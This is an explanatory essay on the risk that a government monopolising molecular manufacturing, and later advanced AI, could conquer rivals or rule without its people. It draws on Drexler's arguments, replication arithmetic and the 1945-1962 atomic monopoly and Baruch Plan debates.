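# Government control of a dominant manufacturing technology as a catastrophic risk, from nanotechnology to AI

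## What molecular manufacturing is, and four ways it could lead to tyranny

Molecular manufacturing is a proposed way of making things with machines too small to see, which would place every atom of a product according to a computer file. Nobody has built such a system. The idea comes chiefly from *Engines of Creation* (1986), in which the American engineer K. Eric Drexler described how such machines might work and affect the world. He expected them to create great wealth, but he also thought the first government to have them could overpower other countries or rule without needing its own people. Writers on nanotechnology argued over that danger for the next twenty years or so, and since about 2014 much the same reasoning has returned in writing on artificial intelligence.

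### From assembler to nanofactory

Ordinary industry handles atoms in bulk. A smith heats and pounds metal, and a chip factory throws atoms at a silicon surface, but both place trillions of atoms only roughly where they are wanted. Even chemists mostly mix their ingredients in a liquid and let the molecules bump into each other. Living cells are more precise because their ribosomes make proteins by joining small building blocks in the order set by a strand of genetic instructions. Drexler took this as proof that a programmable molecular machine can build complex molecules.

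A ribosome can only make proteins, though. Drexler's "assembler" would be a molecular machine that could make a far wider range of things. Directed by a program, its arm would hold a reactive molecule against a chosen spot on a workpiece so that a chemical bond formed there, then fetch the next molecule. A "replicator" is a machine that can copy itself from raw materials. Drexler saw the two as nearly the same hardware. In his view, an assembler system with materials, energy and the right instructions could build another assembler system or, with different instructions, a rocket engine.

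Later designs replaced the vat of tiny self-replicating machines with a nanofactory, a fixed box perhaps small enough for a desk. Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, reported that he and a fellow researcher, Chris Phoenix, had come to think that molecular manufacturing would be simpler and more efficient without self-replicating machines. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Molecular Manufacturing* (2003), assemblers inside the box would each make a block big enough to hold a computer or a motor, and simple robotics would then fasten the blocks together into a full-sized product. The box could not move around or replicate by itself, but an operator could use it to make a second nanofactory at the same cost as any other product. *Molecular Manufacturing* predicted that manufacturing capacity would double in a matter of hours. The political argument therefore still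 holds, because it depends on how fast the machines can be copied and not on whether they can move by themselves.

Three properties together would set a nanofactory apart from a very good machine tool. It would run on common materials. Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?* lists natural gas, propane and acetylene as possible inputs, along with electricity and some means of cooling. It would accept any design file within its range, much as a 3D printer does. And it could make more nanofactories. A government that wants a bigger army today has to wait for steel, machine tools, skilled workers and foreign suppliers. With nanofactories, it could switch from making tractors to making drones by changing a file, and if it had too few nanofactories, it could make more of them first.

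A general-purpose molecular factory would still have limits. In an interview for *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* (2015), an overview by the American charity evaluator GiveWell, Drexler said that the concept does not include a machine able to make any possible object. The factory would build with elements such as carbon, oxygen, nitrogen and silicon, and rearranging their atoms cannot produce uranium. But GiveWell's staff guessed that the centrifuges used to enrich uranium would become much easier to produce. The Federation's article contrasted molecular manufacturing with nuclear technology, which has only a few uses (bombs, power, cancer treatment), so a fairly small international effort has managed to keep control of various parts of it. A factory that could make nearly everything would have many more uses to monitor.

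Laboratories are a very long way from any of this. In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), working at a company in Ottawa, lowered a silicon surface onto single upright molecules so that each left a pair of carbon atoms at a chosen spot. At four degrees above absolute zero, nine such transfers made an X of 18 atoms. Of 197 single placements counted, 184 came out as intended. That is a high rate for this kind of chemistry, but without error correction, a run of a hundred such steps would succeed about once in a thousand tries. Removing atoms has been more reliable. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), at the same company, used a redesigned molecule to pull single silicon atoms off a surface in 163 out of 163 attempts, though their longest sequences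 ran to about ten atoms. Drexler's proposed replicator would contain up to a billion atoms, and scientists still disagree about whether a general system is possible.

### What ten hours of copying would produce

The idea became frightening because Drexler calculated, in the fourth chapter of *Engines of Creation*, that a replicator could copy itself in about 17 minutes. He supposed that one assembler, an arm on a box, has about a million atoms. A working replicator would need several arms, a reader for its instructions, equipment to process chemicals and a simple mechanical computer of roughly 100 million atoms. He put the total below 150 million atoms, then assumed a billion to be safe. He also assumed that an assembler could work as fast as fast enzymes, natural molecular machines that process almost a million molecules a second. At a million atoms per second, assembling a billion atoms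 takes 1,000 seconds.

If the first machine did all the work and its copies sat idle, there would be 36 copies after ten hours. If every copy also makes copies, the number doubles every 1,000 seconds. Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, which allows 36 doublings:

2³⁶ = 68,719,476,736

That is the "over 68 billion" in the book, or about 69 billion. If the atoms weigh about as much as carbon atoms, 69 billion of these machines weigh little more than a milligram. On the same assumption, the growing population would weigh a tonne after about 18 hours and outweigh the Earth after about 38, which agrees with Drexler's "less than a day" and "less than two days".

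The 1,000-second figure matters mainly in the short run. In *Nanosystems*, his later technical book, Drexler claimed only that a production system could double itself in under 10,000 seconds, according to GiveWell. At 10,000 seconds per doubling, one machine would become about a dozen in ten hours. But a one-kilogram nanofactory would still need just thirty doublings, or three and a half days, to become a million tonnes of nanofactories. A tenfold error about speed would therefore delay the holder of the technology by only a few days.

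That assumes nothing limits the copying, but shortages of materials and energy would. In Drexler's own example, raw materials run short first, because the replicator floats in a bottle of chemicals that would be used up long before the machines weighed as much as a planet. A shortage of even a minor ingredient can slow copying. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, a study of replicators that feed on living things, Robert Freitas (2000) noted that existing designs were up to 8 per cent sulphur by weight, whereas the human body is about 0.2 per cent sulphur. Waiting for enough sulphur might make copying take as much as 41 times longer. Replicators also need energy. Natural radioactivity in ordinary rock yields less than a millionth of a watt per cubic metre, while Freitas estimated that typical nanomachines need 100,000 watts per cubic metre or more.

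Waste heat also limits how fast a government could build an arsenal. Freitas assumed that his replicators would use about 100 megajoules for every kilogram they built, nearly all of which would end up as heat. A nanofactory with clean feedstock might do better, but at that rate the last of the thirty doublings needed to reach the million tonnes above would give off heat at more than 5 trillion watts. Freitas (1999), in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, put humanity's energy consumption in 1998 at 12 trillion watts. No country could supply that much power or get rid of that much heat. If production were spread evenly over a month, the same million tonnes would release about 39 billion watts, roughly what forty large power stations produce, and a big industrial country could manage that. So the physical limits rule out machines that outweigh the Earth and an arsenal built overnight, but they do not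 obviously rule out an arsenal built over a few months.

### Four outcomes to keep apart

"Tyranny" loosely means rule that people can neither remove nor safely resist. A totalitarian state is a more specific kind of government that tries to control all of social life and tolerates no independent institution. An ordinary dictatorship often seeks less control. It may jail its opponents and rig elections but leave churches, firms and chess clubs alone as long as they stay out of politics.

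State capture of a technology means that a government gains exclusive or dominant control of it, perhaps by developing it in its own laboratories, by nationalising the company that developed it, or by keeping everyone else out. Political scientists already use "state capture" to mean that private interests control a state, as when a few mine owners write the mining law and choose the judges. Capturing a technology is not in itself tyranny, since a government could have sole control of it and use it decently. The outcome depends on who ends up with power over whom.

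A country could build the first nanofactory in secret, let it multiply for a few months, and then send out enough drones to destroy every rival's laboratories and forbid anyone to rebuild them. That country would then dominate all others. The Federation's article argued that a temporary lead in an arms race would invite a first strike, which would probably end either in "global domination", with harsh measures to deny others the technology, or in a series of increasingly destructive wars. The winner need not be a dictatorship, since its own citizens might still vote while the rest of the world had no say in anything important.

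A state could also stop depending on its own people without attacking anybody. Governments have always needed people to grow food, pay taxes and serve as soldiers, and people who are needed can refuse. If a president cancelled an election today and the country went on strike, trains would stop, tax revenue would fall, and soldiers would eventually begin to question their loyalty. But if nanofactories supplied the government and machines did its policing, the strike would put little pressure on the president. Nanofactories only make goods, though, so somebody would still have to direct the drones and read the surveillance reports. In Drexler's account, advanced AI does this work, and without it this case is much the weakest of the four.

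A small group could use a nanofactory to seize its own state. A defence minister and a dozen officers, for example, could secretly make enough armed robots over some weeks to take the capital and arrest the cabinet. In an ordinary coup, the plotters have to win over, or at least confuse, thousands of soldiers, any of whom may talk, but this group would need only a design file and the password. No foreign country would have lost anything yet, and the legitimate government would be among the victims.

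The remaining possibility is that a control regime set up in good faith, for safety, becomes the tyranny. Suppose that after a near-disaster, governments agree to set up an agency to find every unlicensed nanofactory. Since a nanofactory can fit in a cupboard, the agency gets the right to put sensors in every home. Years later, its director uses the sensors against people who want the agency closed. The invasive powers in this example are realistic. According to the Federation of American Scientists article, once the weapons or the machines that make them had spread, stopping guerrillas from using them would take "inspection of literally every cubic millimeter, or continuous surveillance of entire populations".

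These scenarios could combine in practice. The minister's group might go on to dispense with the population, and a dominant state might rule the world through inspectors. They are worth distinguishing because a remedy for one can make another more likely. A single international body with a monopoly on nanofactories would stop any one country from getting ahead, but it could also become the agency with sensors in every home.

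### Gray goo and terrorism

"Gray goo", which Freitas called perhaps the best-known danger of the technology, is not one of the four because it would be a catastrophe without a ruler. In Drexler's scenario, replicators able to live in the open turn plants, animals and people into more replicators. In 1986 he thought they could reduce the living world to dust in days. Freitas, who called the scenario "global ecophagy", found that at least some versions would be slower. He estimated that replicators that escaped from one place and drifted on the wind would take about a month to reach the whole globe. Replicators that worked slowly enough to avoid detection by their heat, warming the Earth by only about 4°C, would take about 20 months to consume the living world. He also thought such replicators were so hard to design that they were highly unlikely to arise by accident, and Drexler later agreed.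 In 2004 Drexler complained that fear of gray goo had drawn attention away from strategic competition between states.

Terrorists with a nanofactory might mass-produce weapons cheaply, a risk GiveWell lists separately from the disruption of relations between states. A small group could kill a great many people this way without governing any of them. Both accidents and terrorism still bear on tyranny, because they are the best reasons for tight control. The more plausible it is that one careless hobbyist or one terrorist cell could do irreparable harm, the harder it becomes to refuse inspections, even for people who worry that the inspectors could become tyrannical.

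## 1945–1962: the atomic monopoly and the first plans for international control

People had argued about much of this forty years before *Engines of Creation*, in debates about the atomic bomb. The United States was the only country with the bomb for four years, and American advisers drew up a plan for an international agency to control the world's uranium. Later writers on nanotechnology and AI have used those years as a precedent more than any others.

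### Orwell on cheap and expensive weapons

In his October 1945 essay *You and the Atom Bomb*, George Orwell complained that newspapers printed diagrams of protons and neutrons but hardly ever asked how difficult the bomb was to make. He thought the political future depended on the answer. He generally expected despotism when the main weapon was expensive or difficult to make, but "when the dominant weapon is cheap and simple, the common people have a chance". Almost any country could make a flintlock musket, and Orwell thought this had made the American and French revolutions possible. Tanks and bombers need heavy industry, so they strengthen whoever already controls the factories. By his count, five states could fight a large war in 1939 but only three in 1945.

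Building the bomb seemed to require an industrial effort that at most three or four countries could manage. Orwell therefore predicted that two or three "super-states" would each get the bomb and tacitly agree not to use it on one another. They would use it, or threaten to, only against people who could not hit back. Their rulers would be unconquerable from outside and safe from revolt at home, in a permanent "cold war" that might last as long as the slave empires of antiquity.

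Orwell also thought that a bomb as cheap as a bicycle or an alarm clock might have plunged the world back into barbarism, or might have ended the centralised police state. The first nanofactory might cost as much as the atomic bomb project, but the thousandth might cost little more than a bicycle. Whether the first owner let anyone else have one would then determine which half of Orwell's rule applied.

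### Four years with few bombs

The American monopoly lasted from July 1945 to August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later included this gap in a table of technology races. Hardly anyone knew how many bombs the United States had. Senator Brien McMahon complained in a 1949 speech that the public could not tell whether the number was five, fifty or five hundred. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) drew new attention to the speech.

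The official stockpile figures are in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*. The Natural Resources Defense Council, a private organisation, gave higher figures in its *Table of US Nuclear Warheads*.

| Year | U.S. Department of Energy | NRDC |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
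| 1949 | 170 | 235 |

On either count, the arsenal was small for most of the monopoly. Even these totals overstate it, because in the spring of 1947 the United States probably had parts for several bombs but no complete weapon. According to Norris, Cochran and Arkin, the first mass-produced bomb went into production only in March 1949. A little over a month after Hiroshima, Army Air Forces planners had asked for at least 123 bombs, and ideally 466. By the official count, the United States did not have 123 bombs until 1949 or 466 until 1952.

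### Proposals to use the monopoly

The British philosopher Bertrand Russell was the best-known person to suggest using the atomic monopoly while it lasted. He began writing about the bomb three days after Hiroshima, and in *The Atomic Bomb* he called for "new political thinking" (Russell, 1945). Over the next three years he came to argue that the West should press the Soviet Union to accept international control of atomic weapons, and should be ready to fight if it refused. In November 1948, newspapers reported that he had told an audience at Westminster School in London that the West should go to war before the Russians had the bomb. Russell wrote to *The Times* that he had not urged immediate war, only that the West should make its readiness to use force unmistakable to Moscow.

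Scholars still disagree about how far he went, but his version and the newspapers' differ less than they seem to. In a 1959 BBC interview he said that he had expected the Russians to give way, and admitted that anyone who makes such a threat must be prepared to have the bluff called. A government that threatens war to stop a rival from getting a weapon has to decide beforehand what it will do if the rival carries on.

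Some Americans also wanted preventive war. In August 1950, a year after the monopoly had ended, the secretary of the navy, Francis Matthews, called in a speech for starting a war to compel peace. The Truman administration disowned the speech.

### Why the monopoly did not become world rule

In May 1949, while the United States still had its atomic monopoly, a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon told the Joint Chiefs of Staff what the planned atomic attack on Soviet cities would achieve if it succeeded. The officers expected it to cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent but not to make the Soviet Union surrender. They thought Soviet armies could still advance quickly into western Europe, and the United States had by then sent most of its wartime army home. The attack would also have been hard to carry out. *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (Norris,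 2013) describes the first delivery system as a B-29 bomber carrying a single bomb, and B-29s needed overseas bases to reach most Soviet targets.

NSC 68, a secret policy paper of April 1950, rejected preventive war for similar military reasons and added that many Americans would find an unprovoked attack repugnant. Government advisers had already written in 1946 that American reluctance to strike first would put the country at a disadvantage in a world with many atomic powers.

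Historians have to infer how much each of these reasons mattered to President Truman. He may have been willing to hold back even with a thousand bombs, or the shortage of bombs may have meant that he never had to seriously consider the question. The documents show that the military advantage was much smaller than the word "monopoly" suggests, so the case is weaker evidence of restraint than it might seem.

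### The Acheson–Lilienthal report

The United States offered to give up its atomic monopoly while it still held it. In January 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, appointed five consultants to work out how international control could operate. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power authority, chaired the group, which also included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and three industrial executives. Two months later, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) proposed going further than a ban.

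The consultants first considered outlawing the bomb and sending inspectors to check, but they unanimously concluded that this would fail. Most of the work needed for a nuclear power station is also work towards a bomb, so inspectors would have to judge the operators' intentions. A single gaseous diffusion plant for enriching uranium might need 300 inspectors. They would have to question people of any rank and keep track of scientists and perhaps students, which the consultants thought Americans would resent as much as anyone. Inspectors would also have to know as much as the engineers they were inspecting, and few good engineers would want a career policing other people's plants.

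The consultants proposed to take the dangerous work away from nations. An Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium. It would run the mines, refineries, enrichment plants and reactors that make plutonium, and it alone would do research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies could still use radioactive tracers in medicine and run small research reactors. Later they could run power stations on "denatured" fuel, which contained an additive that made it unsuitable for bombs until the additive was removed.

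This made inspection much simpler. If only the Authority may mine uranium, any Norwegian mine is a violation, whatever its stated purpose, and inspectors do not have to trace its ore to check that the use is peaceful. Barnard and colleagues expected the Authority to need large-scale inspection only for raw materials. If the scheme could work, it was because uranium was indispensable and occurred in rich deposits only under special geological conditions. The consultants said the problem would be vastly harder if atomic energy could come from clay or iron.

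The Acheson–Lilienthal Report also considered what would happen if a government seized the Atomic Development Authority's plants on its territory. It did not expect the Authority to be able to stop this, since a United Nations guard would be little more than a token. It therefore proposed spreading plants and stockpiles among the countries, so that if one country seized those on its territory, its rivals would have similar facilities at home and time to respond.

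An agency with the right to send staff into every country could have become oppressive, so the consultants took some precautions. They wanted it to monopolise only what security required. A United Nations body, perhaps the Security Council, would oversee it much as congressional committees oversee American agencies. The Authority might have to make its case to an international court before entering a suspected plant that it had no existing right to enter. It would also have had trouble ruling the countries around its reactors, because it could not defend the reactors themselves. Nobody can say whether the formal limits would have lasted.

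### The Baruch Plan and the Soviet refusal

In *The Baruch Plan* (1946), the financier Bernard Baruch presented the American proposal to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June. He kept most of the consultants' scheme, including the split between dangerous and safe activities, but allowed the Authority "managerial control or ownership" where they had stressed ownership. He was also more cautious about denatured fuel, and thought the public had overestimated its safety.

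Baruch's main addition was that the treaty would fix penalties for illegally having or using a bomb, illegally having or separating bomb material, seizing the Authority's property, wilfully interfering with its work, and running dangerous projects without its licence. Under the United Nations Charter, any of the five great powers could veto action against an offender, including itself. Baruch wanted no veto in these cases because he thought there would be too little time for debate. A country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

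In private, many delegates called the veto clause "unrealistic", according to Time's *Faces to the Sun*. They had a point, because even if a new voting rule had made it legal to punish the Soviet Union, some country would still have had to fight it.

The order of events caused at least as much trouble. Baruch said that once the control system was working and the penalties were in place, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of the ones it had and give the Authority its full technical knowledge. Until then, control would come into effect in stages, beginning with a survey of the world's uranium and thorium. Acheson's committee had said more frankly that the United States need not stop making bombs when it proposed the plan, or even when the Authority opened, and it gave no date for stopping.

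The early stages would have looked one-sided from Moscow. Foreign geologists would have surveyed Soviet territory and the Authority would have taken over Soviet uranium while the United States kept its bombs. If the arrangement collapsed, the Soviet Union would have lost years of work on its own bomb. Barnard and colleagues had recommended the plan to American readers partly because of this imbalance, writing that the United States would be "in a favorable position" if the plan broke down during the transition.

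On 19 June the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed starting instead with a treaty that banned the bomb and required existing stocks to be destroyed within three months. This order had the opposite defect, because the United States would have given up its bombs in return for a promise. Its advisers had just concluded, after two months of work, that nobody could safely rely on one. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, neither side changed its position over the next six months. On 31 December 1946 the Soviet Union, unwilling to surrender its veto, abstained from the vote on Baruch's proposal, and by early 1947 the plan had effectively failed.

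A fairer timetable might not have saved the Baruch Plan. The Soviet papers in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily believe that an agreement was possible or even desirable. By then they had their own bomb project under way. The plan's failure is therefore poor evidence that international control is impossible in general, but it does show how hard it is to order the steps of disarmament so that neither side is exposed partway through.

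### From the first Soviet bomb to Cuba

After August 1949 the two countries had an arms race instead. The official American count rose from 170 weapons in 1949 to 22,229 in 1961 and peaked at 31,255 in 1967, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024). The weapons also became far more powerful, and the arsenal's total explosive force grew from about 4 megatons in 1949 to more than 20,000 in 1960.

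Norris blamed the growth partly on rivalry between the American armed services, each of which wanted its own nuclear weapons. He also blamed the belief that technical superiority would bring security. Chester Barnard, one of Lilienthal's consultants, called this belief "a most deadly illusion" in 1950. The Soviet Union eventually matched each American advance, and each Soviet success gave the Americans a reason to try something else.

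Missiles changed the danger more than the extra warheads did. A bomber takes hours to cross an ocean, but by about 1960 a missile could do it in about half an hour, and a missile based nearby needed only minutes. A government that feared its forces would be destroyed before they could launch had a reason to fire first, and its rival knew this. Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997) uses the years from 1949 to 1962 as a warning of what molecular manufacturing might bring.

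In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy's military advisers wanted to attack the island, but he blockaded it instead. The advisers did not know that Soviet troops there also had short-range nuclear weapons. How close those troops came to using them is uncertain, since Moscow ordered them during the crisis not to do so without its permission. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, removed the missiles in return for a promise not to invade Cuba and a secret promise to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

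During the Cuban missile crisis, the United States still had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, but it could not dictate terms. A few surviving Soviet missiles could have destroyed American cities, which probably ruled out a deliberate first strike. The outcome does not show that rivals reliably adjust to new weapons. Norris thought the world was lucky that the crisis came before the Soviet Union also had mature nuclear forces.

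The rivals also had more than a decade to get used to each other's weapons. Between 1949 and 1961 the American stockpile doubled about seven times, roughly once every twenty months. At the slower of Drexler's two copying rates, a nanofactory would double seven times in less than a day. Even with the limits set by heat and power, governments would have far less time to learn what the other side could do, let alone negotiate.

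### What a bomb cannot do

Orwell was largely right about relations between the great powers, which divided much of the world between them and did not use the bomb on one another, but he was wrong that it would leave their subjects unable to revolt. France tested its first atomic bomb in the Algerian desert in February 1960, and in July 1962 it gave up Algeria after nearly eight years of war. The bomb was no help against guerrillas who lived among the people France was trying to govern. Orwell also did not allow for one of his super-states falling apart, as the Los Angeles Times' *Orwell's 5 greatest essays* (2013) pointed out. The Soviet Union did so in 1991, when it had tens of thousands of warheads.

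Atomic bombs can destroy cities, but a state needs people to search houses and break strikes. Even in 1948, an American government that wanted to rule the Soviet Union would have needed millions of soldiers to occupy it after the bombing. Drexler drew this contrast in 1986, arguing that nanotechnology and AI could enable a state to seize territory and control people as well as destroy them. If he was right, we can learn little from the atomic monopoly about how a monopoly on these technologies would end. Nanofactories could make up for a shortage of weapons and aircraft, and if AI-directed robots replaced soldiers, the size of the Red Army would matter much less.

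The control plan is also a poor fit for nanotechnology, because it relied on controlling uranium. An agency that tried to control the propane used by nanofactories in the same way would have to monitor almost everyone.

The remaining obstacle is political reluctance, which better machines would do least to remove. The evidence that reluctance would prevent an attack comes from one elected government over four years, whose generals were telling it that an attack would not win the war. Nobody knows how reluctant it would have been if the generals had promised a quick victory with few American deaths.

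## 1986: Drexler's argument that states are the traditional danger

Drexler made his case about governments in a few pages of chapter 11 of *Engines of Creation*, under the heading "Engines of Power". Earlier in the chapter he had described two dangers he considered new: replicators running wild and thinking machines that might displace people. He saw states' use of those same machines as a more traditional danger. Governments had always developed technology to extend their military power, he wrote, and military budgets were already paying for research on molecular technology and AI.

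The passage contains two arguments. One is about conquest:

1. States will play the main part in developing assemblers and advanced AI.
2. Assemblers that copy themselves could become abundant within days.
3. They could make almost anything, so a state could have them copy its existing weapons in better materials.
4. Engineers can design new weapons for assemblers to build before any assembler exists.
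5. So the first state to succeed could create a decisive military force faster than any state has done before.
6. Nanomachines and AI can also infiltrate, occupy and govern, which nuclear weapons cannot.
7. So that state could rule what it conquered, perhaps the whole world.

The other is about a state's own people:

8. With the same machines, a state could cheaply watch, overhear and even drug its entire population.
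9. States have needed people because human labour was the foundation of their power.
10. Assemblers and advanced AI together could do that labour.
11. So a state with both could prosper without its people.
12. Totalitarian states killed their citizens by the millions even when they needed workers and found mass killing difficult to organise.
13. So a totalitarian state that no longer needs workers, and can kill easily, may get rid of people wholesale.

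He concluded that the world could not afford to let an oppressive state take the lead.

### Designing weapons before anyone can build them

The claim that assemblers could make "almost anything" is broader than the argument requires, because an army needs only a small part of that range. Most high explosives, for example, consist of carbon, hydrogen, nitrogen and oxygen. In chapter 4 of *Engines of Creation*, Drexler described a vat of assemblers that grows a rocket engine in less than a day. The engine is quite conventional in design but weighs less than a tenth as much as a metal one, because it consists largely of diamond fibres and sapphire. Open Philanthropy (2015) published notes of a conversation in which Drexler said that *Nanosystems* had argued for a smaller range of materials and uses than *Engines of Creation*.

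Copying old weapons would take little thought, but designing new ones normally takes years. Drexler argued that engineers could do this work before the first assembler existed, which he called "design-ahead". A well-funded programme might expect its first assembler in five years. Its engineers would already know roughly what the machine would do, and its building blocks would be atoms, whose behaviour is well understood. They could therefore design its products on a computer while they waited, including a better assembler. Where their calculations were rough, they would leave wide safety margins and prepare alternative designs. Drexler thought companies and countries would certainly do this, because anyone who waited would fall behind. Once the first assembler worked, years of quiet work might turn into hardware very suddenly.

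Drexler expected some of this hardware to be nasty, such as "programmable germs", microscopic machines with computers inside. Ordinary germs are poor weapons partly because they may infect the attacker's own troops, but a programmed germ could, in principle, check whom it had infected or shut down on a set date.

Drexler used Leonardo da Vinci to argue that engineers can design ahead as long as they already have the relevant science. Leonardo drew ball bearings about three hundred years before anyone used them, and his designs were sound because he understood levers and geometry. His flying machines could never have worked, because nobody yet had a science of aerodynamics.

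The atomic bomb project shows that a weapon designed in advance can work the first time, but also that a single surprise about the material can delay it by a year. The laboratory at Los Alamos had essentially finished designing its uranium bomb by early 1945, months before the factories had produced enough uranium for one. The Americans dropped it on Hiroshima without first testing a complete one, and it worked. They had also planned a plutonium bomb of similar design, but in 1944 they found that plutonium from reactors gave off too many stray neutrons, which would have started the chain reaction too early. They had to abandon that design and move most of the laboratory to a much more complicated one, which took another year and which they tested before using.

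Drexler expected computers to take over more and more of the work of design. One of his examples was EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat of Stanford University used to design a fleet for a futuristic naval war game in 1981. Lenat gave it the game's two hundred pages of rules and a simulator for battles between fleets. It ran overnight, improving one fleet after another, and Lenat discarded the bad ones in the morning. He credited himself with about 60 per cent of the results. The other players laughed at the fleet, but it won. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and Lenat won again with a very different fleet. In 1983 they told him they would cancel the competition if he entered and won again.

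EURISKO could practise with the complete rules of the war it was going to fight, which no general can do. A real state would have to guess at its rival's defences. If it guessed wrong, it might need a very different fleet, and it might find out only after attacking.

### From a working assembler to a working army

Say a state gets an assembler some time before any rival, and call that lead L. The state must still finish and test its designs (T), produce the weapons (P), and deploy them with people or machines that can use them (D). It is ready before its rival has an assembler only if

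T + P + D < L

Fast copying makes P small. In *Engines of Creation 2.0*, a twentieth-anniversary edition, Drexler (2006) estimated that a ten-kilogram factory could make ten kilograms of products "in hours or less". A state with 100,000 of these factories could make 100,000 ten-kilogram drones in, say, five hours. At Freitas's figure of 100 megajoules per kilogram, that would take about 5.6 billion watts, the output of half a dozen large power stations.

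But fast copying does little to shorten T or D. A state with a two-year lead that needs eighteen months for testing, one for production and three for deployment will be ready two months before its rival has an assembler. Cutting production to a single day would gain it one more month. With a one-year lead, it would be too late even if production took no time.

Drexler argued that engineers today have to test so much because ordinary materials are unpredictable. Nobody can say in advance how a new alloy will behave after ten million bends, because that depends on tiny cracks and the details of how it was made. He thought a product with every atom in its planned place should behave much more as calculated. Where engineers still needed experiments, assemblers could build microscopic apparatus in minutes and run a million experiments at once.

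This is a reasonable answer for molecular machines, if assemblers work at all. But in his notes, Drexler claims the millionfold speed-up over large-scale experiments only for molecular ones. Full-sized weapons still have to move at ordinary speeds. An air force that wants to know whether its drones can cross a defended city in a snowstorm has to wait for a snowstorm or rely on a simulation.

Modern weapons can take years to become usable after the first one is built. The American F-35 fighter first flew in December 2006, but the Marine Corps did not declare its first squadron ready for combat until July 2015. Software and testing took up much of that time. A nanofactory would not have shortened either, though Drexler's automated engineers might have. A government at war can also accept far more risk, as the United States did when it used a plutonium bomb 24 days after first testing one.

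In *My Critique Of Drexler*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson quotes a later version of the argument, in which Drexler observes that competitors in nuclear weapons, satellites, computer chips and stealth aircraft usually reached each threshold years apart. Drexler thought the leader in molecular manufacturing could finish development and scale up more quickly, which could make the gap in capabilities much wider. This is easier to defend than a victory within days, because a state with a lead of several years would have time for some slow tests.

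Drexler's 1986 remark that, with swift replicators or advanced AI, "a lag of a single day could be fatal" is much harder to defend. The leader would need tested weapons in place, or nearly so, by the day its rival caught up. Drexler also expected every serious competitor to design ahead, so the state in second place would have its own design files ready and would be behind only by the length of the lead. A sudden breakthrough in production therefore leads to a sudden military victory only if the leader has already done most of the slow work or has a long lead.

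### Machines that can occupy a country

Drexler wrote that even the most ruthless police have no use for nuclear weapons, because a bomb "can only blast things". They do have a use for bugs, drugs and assassins, and he thought nanomachines and AI would be flexible enough to do that sort of work. In chapter 12, he argued that it made some sense for a country to give up its nuclear weapons and rely on popular resistance, because the bomb is so little help against guerrillas. He saw no such hope against nanotechnology and AI, which an aggressive state could use to rule or exterminate "even a nation of Gandhis, or of armed and dedicated freedom fighters".

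Gandhi is a good example because his method depended on the rulers' need for Indian workers. Fewer than 200,000 Britons could govern more than 300 million Indians only because Indians staffed the police, the railways and the tax offices. Gandhi asked Indians to stop cooperating. If the police and the railways could have run without workers, Indians would have had much less cooperation to withdraw.

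A government could turn the same machines on its own citizens. Drexler imagined assemblers filling homes and streets with miniature surveillance devices. AI systems that understood speech would listen, so the state would not have to employ half the population to spy on the other half. In 1989 the East German secret police had about 90,000 staff and well over 100,000 informers for some 16 million people, and they still missed most conversations. Software that understands speech is now common, so this part of the scheme no longer depends on nanotechnology.

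Drexler also hoped for tiny machines that would enter the body and repair damaged cells, but he warned that a state could use similar machines to tranquillise or lobotomise whole populations. Governments already spied on, tortured and drugged people, and he thought advanced technology would merely extend what they could do.

### States as evolved systems

Drexler based his expectations of governments on a theory that states had evolved, much as animals have, and that their institutions had spread through growth, splitting, imitation and conquest. He compared states with dogs, which have evolved largely to please people because people decided which dogs survived and bred. States can also benefit from pleasing people, but their existence has depended on being able to use people as leaders, police and soldiers.

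In Drexler's view, nobody fully controls a state, even though people carry out everything it does. Presidents complain that they lack power, officials have to follow rules, and voters curse the government they supposedly run. Even a king had to respect the traditions of monarchy to stay king.

Earlier in the book, Drexler listed questions to ask about anything that evolves, including what gets copied, how it varies and what determines its success. These are hard to answer for states. Only about two hundred exist, few have disappeared since 1945, and they deliberately copy parts of one another's laws. Selection has therefore had far less to act on among states than in dog breeding. Drexler admitted that the comparison captures only one aspect of a complex reality. It is a useful reminder that a state can do things that none of its members wants, but it is too loose to predict what any particular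 state will do.

If states keep people because they can use them, machines that do people's work could remove that reason. Drexler wrote that most people in most states are workers, "larval workers" or people who raise workers, and that most of those workers make, move or grow things. Assemblers would make that work unnecessary. Advanced AI could replace engineers, scientists, administrators and even leaders. A state with both would not need to control its people because it could "simply discard people", in principle all of them.

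Drexler thought that how a state treated people it no longer needed would depend on whether it existed to serve them or they existed to serve it. He thought democracies came at least roughly close to serving the people. If a democracy no longer needed people as bureaucrats or taxpayers, some of the results might be welcome. A state that had evolved to exploit people would have little reason to keep them alive. He found some grim consolation in the thought that a state able to enslave people biologically would probably just kill them instead.

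By Drexler's own theory, though, democracies should be less safe than this. If governments tried to please people partly because they needed their taxes and service, a democracy that needs neither has less reason to please them. Drexler could reply that democratic institutions such as elections would not disappear overnight. In chapter 12 he wrote that people can live with democratic governments that have the physical power to kill them because these governments are "fairly tame and stable". But then law and habit are what protect people, and the government's need for their labour matters much less.

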